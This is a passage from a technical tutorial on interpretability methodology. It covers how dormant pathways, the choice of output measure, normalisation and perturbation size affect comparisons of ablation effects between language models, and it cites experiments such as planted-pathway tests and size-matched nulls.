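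Ablating part of this circuit can activate the same pathway. The third input number is 1 on every natural input, so it carries no information. It only holds the third unit at zero. Setting this number to zero makes the third unit output 1 on both class-A inputs, which raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the number's mean is also 1.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to a claim about dependence, because that claim concerns how the model works on ordinary inputs, but it is no objection to the claim that an intervention can control a behaviour. A divergence can also be harmless on some prompts and harmful on others. In an extended version of the circuit, the same patch gives class A in most contexts but a third class in a few, where no natural input would have produced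 it. Any check should therefore cover the same kinds of prompts as the comparison.

### An earlier dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already debated a case of this kind, which Makelov and colleagues found while studying *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction in a model's activations. Copying the state along that direction from one prompt into another should make the model answer as if a chosen feature of the prompt had changed. On the task with Mary, John and a missing name, patching along a direction that DAS found inside one MLP of GPT-2 small removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Yet patching the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

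To explain this, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into two parts. The first varies between prompts, but the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero, so it can't affect the output by itself. The second can affect the output but barely varies. Patching along the full direction uses the variation in the first part to change the second. Removing the first part reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. They called this an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a dormant pathway that looks like one the model uses.

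Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-value network above, the third value carries the signal, but splitting its direction in the same way leaves only 20% of the effect. They also read the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the patched model switched to the other name on only 4.2% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the preference is a lot for one component, since a few such components together would change the answer. On a second task, recalling facts, Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been fitted to a single pair of facts and might not work on any other.

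It is harder to settle whether the MLP contains two directions whose effects normally cancel. If it does, patching one of them would reveal something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely to be common, partly because they could find similar directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Ablation raises the same question, since removing one of two cancelling directions can have a large effect even if the pair together contributes nothing. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

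Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. This way, they don't have to decide what counts as an illusion. To a first approximation, patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the rest of the state counteracts it. Training that rewards large effects selects such directions, so a larger effect is not better evidence by itself. They also note that a learned direction can activate a hidden pathway even when the change it makes is no larger than the natural difference between two prompts.

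### Why distance from natural states is a poor test

One obvious check measures how far the altered state lies from the states the model produces naturally. This check is hard to evaluate because nobody can see which interventions on a real network succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their experiments cover 1,405,500 interventions.

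Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input to a later MLP. Its threshold is slightly higher than the largest value that any benchmark prompt reaches along that direction, so it outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the input past the threshold activates the unit. Liu and Chen run every intervention once with the planted units enabled and once with them disabled. If the intervention gives the intended answer only when the units are enabled, they label it a *wrong-mechanism success*.

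Liu and Chen then tested whether an altered state's distance from natural states could separate these wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. One measure was the distance to the nearest natural state. Another, the local-PCA distance, is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance level.

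On a task where the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. On subject-verb agreement, neither measure exceeded 0.62.

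Distance also doesn't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small synthetic network, thresholds low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

Nearest-neighbour distance does somewhat better when the test includes unsuccessful interventions. Liu and Chen also scored all interventions on whether the planted units supplied more than half of the decision, and distance reached 0.53 to 0.84. This range may be more relevant to ablations, since an ablation has no intended answer, but it's still too low to conclude that one model's ablation results are trustworthy and another's aren't.

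### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. It measures how much of the decision remains when later neurons have to stay within their normal ranges, and it works in four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each MLP neuron after the intervention, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of its values at the final token, separately for each answer.
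2. Apply the intervention. Note which answer the model gives and the logit difference L between the two possible answers.
3. Apply the intervention again, but move any neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest end. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives corrected input. Call the new logit difference L′.
4. Divide the support that the answer lost by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

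With L counted as positive when it favours the answer given, the score is

max(0, L − L′) / median natural |L|

If the median natural difference is 4 and clamping reduces the difference from 6 to 1, the score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. A score above 1 means that out-of-range activity contributed more to the difference than a typical natural prompt produces in total. Harmless divergence scores zero because it doesn't change the later neurons.

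This test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. Some of this performance is built into the setup, because clamping switches off any planted unit that is zero on every natural prompt, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined the right answer.

The more informative pathways spread their signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The test's score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. This is because, as in the disc example, clamping each neuron separately confines the state to a box whose corners natural states never reach. A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B,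 but on the pronoun task it scored 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or earlier positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when a learned direction changed the output but a whole-state patch did not, much of the effect ran through attention weights. Self-repair is another problem, because clamping can itself cause later components to compensate.

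### How often this happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, because planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common such pathways are. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models scored above 1, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. In a small comparison without the chat format, they found 0 cases among 591 successes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1 among 599 in its instruction-tuned version.

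The exception came from a restricted form of DAS, which had to avoid both the directions in which the state varies most and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement scored above 1 when the search excluded only one of the main directions of variation (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). All were at the final token. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar search that excluded only one main direction succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes scored above 1. The Qwen cases are only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism, but they show that two models can respond very differently to the same procedure.

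The low figures suggest that neurons seldom left their ranges, but they are little evidence against unnatural combinations of activations. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80% to 94% of successes that came through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed in range.

Searching for an effect seems to increase the risk. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut that share to under 5% and slightly lowered the success rate.

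### What carries over to ablation

Liu and Chen built their test for patching and alignment search, where an intervention is meant to produce a particular answer. Their AUROCs, the 0.8% figure and the cut-off of 1 don't transfer to ablation, because ablation has no target answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise say their numbers don't carry over.

The underlying problem also applies to ablation, because it comes from combining values that don't occur together in the model, whatever the purpose. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used a method closely related to ablation. They removed activity along a direction fitted to imitate an edit to a stored fact, scaling the removal freely. This could closely reproduce the edit's effect on the model's answers, but almost none of that effect remained when they dropped the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero.

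Ablating a head picked from the architecture should be safer than ablating a direction chosen for its large effect, because no search has selected the head for that. Optimal ablation has the opposite bias, because it searches for the *smallest* effect.

### Running a check in both models

The clamping test needs some changes before a researcher can use it to compare ablations. Liu and Chen didn't test the modified version, so it is better for raising doubts about an effect size than for correcting one.

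1. Record the natural range of every later MLP neuron separately in each model, pooling all answers. Use the same prompts, cut-offs and layers for both, and keep these prompts separate from those used for the ablation. A fine-tuned model needs its own ranges, because its normal activity may differ from the base model's.
2. Clamp each intact model. If its output changes noticeably, the ranges are too narrow.
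3. Measure the ablation effect in each model without clamping, then again with clamping in both the intact and the ablated run.
4. Plant a hidden pathway in a copy of each model and confirm that the check detects it. Otherwise, a clean result in one model may only mean that the check is less sensitive there.

Suppose the ablation effect is 3.0 in model A and 1.5 in model B, and clamping reduces these to 1.2 and 1.4. Model A's effect is now 0.2 smaller than model B's instead of 1.5 larger, so the original gap is poor evidence that model A depends more on the component. If clamping had reduced the effects only to 2.9 and 1.4, the gap would still be 1.5, and neurons leaving their ranges would not explain it.

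Clamping can also increase an effect, for instance when a backup component would have to leave its normal range to compensate for the ablation. If the effect increases in only one of the two models, this suggests that they differ in self-repair, in which case the unclamped effects hide part of the difference in how much the models depend on the ablated feature.

The researcher can test whether an ablation acts by changing later attention patterns by repeating it with those patterns held at their values from the intact run. This also blocks legitimate effects that depend on such changes, so a large change in the measured effect calls for a closer look but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. None of these checks rules out damage caused by the size of the perturbation alone. Ruling that out requires a size-matched null.

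If one model fails the check, changing the replacement value is often the easiest fix to try. In the four-number circuit, ablating to the mean instead of zero removed the false effect completely. In the three-value network, no constant would have helped, because the problem was the choice of direction. It is better there to ablate the three hidden values one at a time.

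## Choosing the output measure and its scale

Even when an ablation keeps a model close to its ordinary states, the size of the effect depends on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose an ablation takes model A from 95% to 85% accuracy and model B from 70% to 55%. B loses more percentage points, 15 against 10. But A's error rate triples, from 5% to 15%, while B's rises only by half, from 30% to 45%. The *log-odds* of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), reflects both the correct answers and the errors:

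- Model A: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.85/0.15) = 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21
- Model B: ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

On this scale, A loses almost twice as much as B. Both calculations are correct, and we can't determine from the four accuracies alone which model the ablation damaged more.

### What each measure registers

Common measures differ in what they respond to, where they stop responding, and whether they depend on the overall size of a model's logits. The last column shows what happens to each measure when we multiply every logit by a constant k > 1.

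| Measure | What it registers | Where it stops responding | Effect of multiplying all logits by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the right answer comes first | Whenever the leading answer stays the same | None |
| Rank | The right answer's place among all tokens | Whenever the order stays the same | None |
| Probability | The probability of the right answer | Near 0 and near 1 | Changes, by no fixed factor |
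| Log-probability, or loss | The same, on a logarithmic scale | Near probability 1 | Changes, by no fixed factor |
| Logit difference | The right answer's lead over a chosen wrong one | Nowhere | Multiplied by k |
| KL divergence | Any change in the next-token distribution | When both distributions favour the same token almost completely | Changes, by no fixed factor |

Accuracy and rank can miss large changes. If an ablation cuts the right answer's lead from 5 logits to 0.1, accuracy stays the same. A further loss of 0.2 then changes the answer, so that small loss looks like the whole effect. For the same reason, the disputed patch in GPT-2 small nearly halved the preference for the right name but seldom switched the answer. Makelov and colleagues chose the fractional fall in logit difference as their main measure because they thought it reflected a patch's success better than accuracy.

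Probability changes continuously with the logits, but unevenly. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Log-probability is also uneven, changing little when the probability is close to 1. An ablation that takes a model from 99.9999% to 99% lowers log-probability by only 0.01 nats, but lowers log-odds by 9.2. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) recommends log-odds for this reason. Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so it also changes little in this range.

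The logit difference has no such limit, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. Components add to the residual stream, so apart from the final normalisation, a head that adds 1 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other heads contribute. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that favours all names. But the difference can shrink because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose, so it helps to examine each logit separately. General damage that flattens the whole distribution also shrinks the difference.

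KL divergence is useful when no single wrong answer stands out. Unlike the change in loss, it doesn't show whether an ablation helped or hurt. If ablating a head makes the right answer more likely, the loss falls, but the KL divergence from the intact model rises, just as it would if the right answer became less likely. KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

### Experiments on the choice of measure

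The best-known test of these differences used models from the GPT-2 generation. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) did the reverse of an ablation. They corrupted the prompt, then restored one part of the model at a time. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they compared the total effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens.

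| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under noise, the last token matters more than the middle tokens if the measure is probability, but less if it is logit difference. The choice of measure therefore reversed the conclusion even within a single model.

Zhang and Nanda also found a floor effect. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer on the name task, so restoring them should lower that answer's probability. But the probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could barely fall. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant below −0.027. Head 10 of layer 11 scored −0.022, so it was detectable with logit difference but not with probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced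 all the names in the sentence, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head was detectable with probability. The same floor limits ablations in a weak model. If model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.03 when intact, no ablation can lower that probability by more than 3 percentage points.

Later results are mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues, reviewing work on the name task, report that different pairings of corruption method and measure find different sets of heads, and that none recovers the whole known circuit. *Weight Patching* (2026) found much closer agreement: the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were nearly the same whether components were ranked by KL divergence or by the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. That is reassuring for identifying which components matter in one model, but it doesn't show that effect sizes are comparable across models.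 Two measures can rank components identically within each model and still give different answers about which model was affected more.

### Checkpoints with different confidence

Raw logit differences are especially risky across checkpoints, because training can change the size of all the logits together. Take a model and a copy in which we have doubled the final matrix that produces the logits. Both carry out the same computation up to that matrix and always rank the tokens in the same order, so it would be odd to say that one depends more on some head than the other does. Now ablate the same head in both. In the original, the right answer's lead falls from 3 to 1. In the copy, it falls from 6 to 2. With only two possible answers, the measures give:

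| Measure | Original | Copy with doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in logit difference | 2 | 4 |
| Loss in probability | 22 points | 12 points |
| Loss in log-probability | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Loss in accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the logit difference lost | 67% | 67% |

The copy seems to depend on the head twice as much as the original does when the effect is measured by logit difference, but about half as much when it is measured by probability. Only two measures give the same result for both models. These are the effect as a share of the logit difference, and accuracy, which doesn't change in either model.

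Real checkpoints also differ in logit scale. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) plotted both logits and probabilities, partly because different models "often have different absolute logit scales". They also found that the logit differences between answer choices kept growing during training. Ablating the same component could therefore have a larger raw effect at a late checkpoint than at an early one only because the scale had grown.

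Fine-tuning for chat has a large effect on confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than their base models, with or without the chat format. Neither result is a direct measure of logit scale, but a model can only give one token near-certain probability if that token's logit is far above the rest.

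One possible correction is to divide the more confident model's logits by a constant, called a *temperature*, until its confidence matches the other model's. This preserves the ranking of the tokens, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) explains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's confidence to choose a temperature for the post-trained one. They fit it only on prompts where the two models agree. On the other prompts, the base model's confidence underestimates the post-trained model's accuracy, so including them would make the temperature too high.

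Even a well-chosen temperature removes only differences in the overall scale of the logits. *Probabilistic Calibration* tried a range of temperatures on base models, and none produced the combination of valid answers and well-matched probabilities that fine-tuning did, so fine-tuning evidently does more than rescale the logits.

### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Experimental psychologists met this problem decades ago. They say two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other, as when an ablation lowers model B's accuracy by more than model A's. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall, tested after 5 and 20 seconds, falls further in one of two conditions. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the probability of recall, which the experiment measures, relates to the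 information in memory, which it doesn't measure. Loftus drew four increasing curves that might relate the two. Under two of them, people forget faster in the condition where recall falls further. Under the third, they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forget faster in the other condition.

A *monotone* change of scale stretches or squeezes the measure without changing the order of any two scores. Loftus showed that such a change can remove or reverse any interaction that doesn't cross over, but that no such change can remove a true crossover. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the first point with a 100 km car journey. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

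Psychologists had mostly overlooked the point. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on ageing and classed only four as nonremovable. Of 100 students and staff who answered their questionnaire, four recognised a removable interaction.

Applying the rule to two models and one ablation means comparing the models' ranges from ablated to intact score. If A's range contains B's, as when A falls from 95% to 55% and B from 70% to 65%, A lost more on every monotone scale, because any stretch that enlarges B's loss enlarges A's by at least as much. The ranges in the opening example, 85–95% and 55–70%, don't overlap, so one scale can stretch the upper range and another the lower, and either model can come out as the more damaged.

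With two components, a crossover looks like this:

| Accuracy | Intact | X ablated | Y ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 55% |

Ablating X might do more damage than ablating Y in model A but less in model B. Putting each model's scores on its own increasing scale would not change this reversal, because each ordering compares two scores from the same model. The reversal would therefore remain even if one model were more confident than the other.

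The crossover supports the claim that X matters more than Y in A and less than Y in B. It doesn't show that A depends on X more than B does, because the ranges for X (80–95% and 65–70%) don't overlap, so a change of scale could reverse which drop is larger. For Y, the order reverses even between familiar scales. B loses more percentage points (15 against 5), but A loses more log-odds (0.75 against 0.65).

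Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the argument from interactions to every effect in a two-by-two design. With two models, each intact and ablated, there are three effects: the average difference between models, the average effect of the ablation, and the interaction. They argue that the smallest of the three, which in the opening example is the interaction, is always uninterpretable.

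These rules cover rescaling the final scores, but switching from accuracy to logit difference in a language model also changes what the researcher averages. For example, ablating X might leave the correct answer's logit ahead by 5 on one prompt and behind by 1 on another, while ablating Y leaves it ahead by 1 on both. X then does more damage by accuracy (50% for X, 100% for Y), but Y does more by average logit difference (2 for X, 1 for Y). A crossover in accuracy may therefore disappear in logit difference, so the researcher needs to check both.

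Floors and ceilings also complicate the comparison. Loftus assumed that no score was at either extreme. If an ablation lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 50% and model B's from 70% to 50% on a two-option task, A's range contains B's, but both models are now at chance. Their accuracies would look the same even if the ablation had removed far more from B than was needed to bring it to chance. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn particularly against conditions that are too easy or too hard, where a test can rarely detect small differences. If a model is already at chance, the lack of an ablation effect is very little evidence about whether the model depends on what was ablated.

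### Dividing by a baseline

Researchers often make raw effects comparable by turning them into ratios, most simply by dividing by the intact model's score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers, divides each effect by the model's original preference, so that 1.0 means the intervention removed the preference completely. The division cancels any constant that multiplies all the logits, as in the doubled copy above.

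The division only makes sense if zero on the chosen scale means that nothing is left. A single raw logit fails this test, because adding the same number to every logit changes the percentage but not the model's behaviour. Accuracy is also a poor fit, since a model that guesses between two options still scores 50%. Here is the opening example again, on a task with two options:

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Larger loss |
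|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 15 | B |
| Share of accuracy | 11% | 21% | B |
| Share of accuracy above chance | 22% | 75% | B |
| Log-odds | 1.21 | 0.65 | A |
| Share of log-odds | 41% | 76% | B |

Switching to log-odds puts A ahead, but dividing the drop in log-odds by its baseline puts B ahead again. The undivided drop measures how much support the answers lost, and the divided drop measures that loss as a fraction of the support they had before the ablation.

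### Dividing by the clean-to-corrupted gap

If each prompt has a corrupted partner, the researcher can use both ends of the scale. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies what makes a model begin a citation, and scores a patch as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. Zhang and Nanda use the same ratio. A score of 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean one. For an ablation in the clean run, the corresponding share lost is (clean − ablated) / (clean − corrupted). This ratio cancels a constant added to every score as well as one that multiplies them, but it doesn't cancel a nonlinear change. Nor is 1 a maximum. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference.

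The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. An error of 0.1 in the numerator moves the score by 0.025 if the gap is 4, and by 0.5 if the gap is 0.2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one version of a task, an empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, so the denominator was close to zero. Two estimates for the same circuit could differ by roughly 122 percentage points just because the test prompts changed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace extremely poor scores on individual prompts to the same cause. These scores tend to be worst where the full model's own gap is small, and they don't indicate a defective circuit.

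A weak model has small gaps on many prompts, so dividing by the gap can make its components look unusually important. The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the ablation reduces them by 1 and 0.2. The separate ratios are 0.25 and 2, which average 1.13. Dividing the average reduction by the average gap gives 0.29. The second method keeps a single prompt with a very small gap from dominating the result, though it also fails if the average gap is close to zero.

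*How Do LLMs Cite?* avoids small gaps by keeping only prompts on which the clean and corrupted runs show clear, opposite preferences. A comparison of two models must use only prompts that pass this filter for both models. Otherwise, each model's average comes from a different set of prompts. Even then, the result covers only the prompts that pass for both, which may be a small and easy part of the task.

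### Dividing by a full restoration

A third kind of denominator is the effect of a much larger intervention in the same model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use it to compare the effects of *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They gave each model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the right behaviour on a new question. Their score for an intervention c over n prompts is

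E(c) = [(1/n) Σ Δᵢ(c)] / [(1/n) Σ Gᵢ]

Δᵢ(c) is how much the intervention increases the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative on prompt i. Gᵢ is the same increase when the experimenters replace the final token's vector, at the chosen layer and every later one, with its value from a prompt whose examples are correct. This full restoration produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models.

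If the answer were a single token, Gᵢ would equal the clean-to-corrupted gap, because the last layer's output at the final token determines the prediction. Shih and colleagues score complete answers, including the end marker, so Gᵢ can differ from that gap. They stress that the restoration is a reference and not an upper limit, and E(c) can exceed 1.

Multiplying their scores by the reference gains recovers the raw effects:

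| Model and task | Reference gain | Normalised effect of steering | Raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | 4.41 nats | 0.544 | 2.40 nats |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish | 2.64 nats | 0.824 | 2.17 nats |

Steering has a slightly larger raw effect in Qwen but a larger normalised effect in Llama. The order reverses only because Llama's reference gain, the denominator, is smaller, which shows how much the denominator can affect a normalised comparison. The confidence intervals for the two normalised effects overlap, and the models performed different tasks, so neither order is strong evidence about the models themselves.

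An equivalent for ablation would divide the effect of ablating one head by the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place. This ratio gives the head's effect relative to everything the model carries there. That is a sensible basis for comparing checkpoints, but it can mislead if fine-tuning changes the denominator. Suppose ablating a head has an effect of 1 nat in both checkpoints, while replacing the whole state has an effect of 4 nats in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. The head's share doubles from 25% to 50%, although its own effect hasn't changed.

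None of these ratios corrects for the size of the intervention, which would require accounting for the perturbation norm. A removable difference also remains removable under all of them. For comparing checkpoints, the share of the clean-to-corrupted gap in logit difference is a reasonable main measure if the gap is large in both models. The researcher should choose this measure before seeing the results and report the numerator, denominator and accuracy beside it, so that readers can see whether the order depends on the division.

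## Accounting for the size of the intervention

Two ablations that follow the same rule can shift the residual stream by very different amounts. Replacing one head's output with its mean might shift the stream by 2% of its length, while replacing another's shifts it by 20%. The second ablation will probably do more damage, but a random shift of the same size might too. Before concluding that the model depends more on the second head, a researcher has to separate the effect of losing the head's information from the effect of the shift's size.

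### Absolute and relative norm

An ablation that replaces a component's value x with r adds the vector Δ = r − x to the residual stream. The *absolute perturbation norm* is the length of this vector, ‖Δ‖. The *relative perturbation norm* is ‖Δ‖/‖h‖, where h is the residual stream at the same point. When a researcher zeroes a dictionary latent whose direction has length 1, the absolute norm equals the latent's activation.

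The norm depends on the replacement value. Resampling typically moves a component √2 times as far as mean ablation does, which is why it doubled the effect in the earlier linear example.

Relative norms are usually better for comparing layers or models, because each layer of a modern transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Adding a vector of length 5 therefore matters more when the stream has length 50 than when it has length 500. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) defines its doses relative to the stream. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the median residual stream after that layer, measured on a fixed passage without its first token. Excluding the first token is sensible because its activations can be extreme. In one released dictionary, Noël found that including it changed the explained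 variance from 0.863 to −3.5. The median also depends on the passage, so two implementations with the same nominal dose may add vectors of different lengths.

Fine-tuned models can each need a differently scaled intervention. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a fixed steering dose had exactly zero effect in two of seven runs. When the experimenters scaled the dose to each model's activation norm, all seven responded. The responses were still small compared with the noise and didn't rise steadily with the dose, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the direction matters.

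### Dividing by the norm

The simplest correction is to divide the effect by the perturbation norm. Noël recommends this for dictionary latents because it reversed the result of one comparison. Noël compared the least frequently active 10% of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of matching frequency from an untrained, random dictionary (40 latents against 35), ablating each latent and measuring the KL divergence.

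| Measure | Trained relative to untrained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL per unit of norm | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

Each ratio is the median over all pairs of one trained and one untrained latent. Both intervals exclude 1, so the same trained latents have significantly smaller effects than the untrained ones on the first measure and significantly larger effects on the second.

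The reversal is possible because ablating different latents pushes the stream by different amounts. The median norm of the push ran from 3.60 for the least frequently active tenth of latents to 14.76 for the most frequently active tenth. The gap between the two groups in the table was smaller, since the change from 0.683 to 1.687 implies that pushes in the untrained dictionary were roughly 2.5 times as long as those in the other group.

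Dividing by the norm assumes that the effect grows in proportion to it, but KL divergence doesn't grow that way for small perturbations. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, the KL divergence from the model's own prediction is at its minimum when there is no perturbation. Its slope there is zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one:

KL ≈ ½ k s²

Here s is the perturbation norm and k is the model's sensitivity in that direction. Two latents with equal sensitivity and Noël's extreme norms would give these results (with k = 0.02):

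| | Norm 3.60 | Norm 14.76 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.13 | 2.18 | 17 |
| KL / norm | 0.036 | 0.148 | 4.1 |
| KL / norm² | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |

A 4.1-fold difference in norm produces a 17-fold difference in KL, so dividing KL by the norm once still leaves a 4.1-fold difference between equally sensitive latents. If this rule held exactly for Noël's two groups, dividing by the norm a second time would increase the trained latents' advantage, raising the ratio from 1.687 to about 4.2.

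Some evidence suggests that the quadratic rule did not hold exactly. Noël found that after dividing effects by the norm, how often a latent was active no longer predicted its effect. Under the quadratic rule, one factor of the norm would remain after the division, and frequently active latents had larger norms, so frequency should still have predicted the effect. Either KL grew more slowly than the square of the norm in these experiments, or the frequently active latents had less sensitive directions.

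Which power of the intervention size to divide by also depends on the output measure. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the quadratic formula with the measured effects of small perturbations. The formula predicted KL divergence well once the perturbations were large enough to measure. But the loss on the correct token changed mostly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so dividing by the size once would suit it better, provided that increases and decreases on different prompts don't cancel.

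An ablation may also be too large for either rule to hold. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses the quadratic formula for small random noise, but measures the KL directly when it deletes part of a hidden state. KL can also level off once the output has changed about as much as it can. If two latents with norms 3.60 and 14.76 both produce a KL of 2 for this reason, dividing by the squared norm makes the first look about 17 times as important as the second.

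### Matching the norm with a control

Researchers can avoid choosing a power by using a control of the same size. They run the real ablation and then a *size-matched null*, a perturbation with the same norm, applied at the same place, but unrelated to what the component computed. The *content effect* is the damage from the ablation minus the damage from the null.

Kousar and Zia developed this method for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision models combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence and carry a running state forward. Researchers usually use ablation to find out what each type of block does. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its mean over 256 images, then compared the resulting damage with the damage from two kinds of null.

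The *shuffled null* randomly reorders the entries of Δ, using the same reordering for every image and token. For example, (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). This keeps the vector's length but changes its direction. The *sign-flip null* reverses the sign of randomly chosen entries, so large values stay in the same positions. It is a weaker control because about half the entries are unchanged.

The study tested three sizes of MambaVision and two attention-only models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles for each block. In the smallest MambaVision, ablating the attention block L2B4 did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled nulls at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the damage gives no sign that the block's information mattered, though a standard analysis would call L2B4 the model's most important block. Ablating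 it also moved the residual stream more than ablating any other block in the model, by 0.30 of the stream's length.

The other blocks in that model gave similar results. Across its 12 blocks, the damage from the real ablations and from the nulls had a rank correlation of 0.83, and the real ablation did significantly more damage than its null in only one block. The table gives results for all five models. Its values are in percentage points, except for the content share in the last column, which the next part explains.

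| Model | Mean damage per block | Mean content effect | Largest effect, ablation worse | Largest effect, null worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
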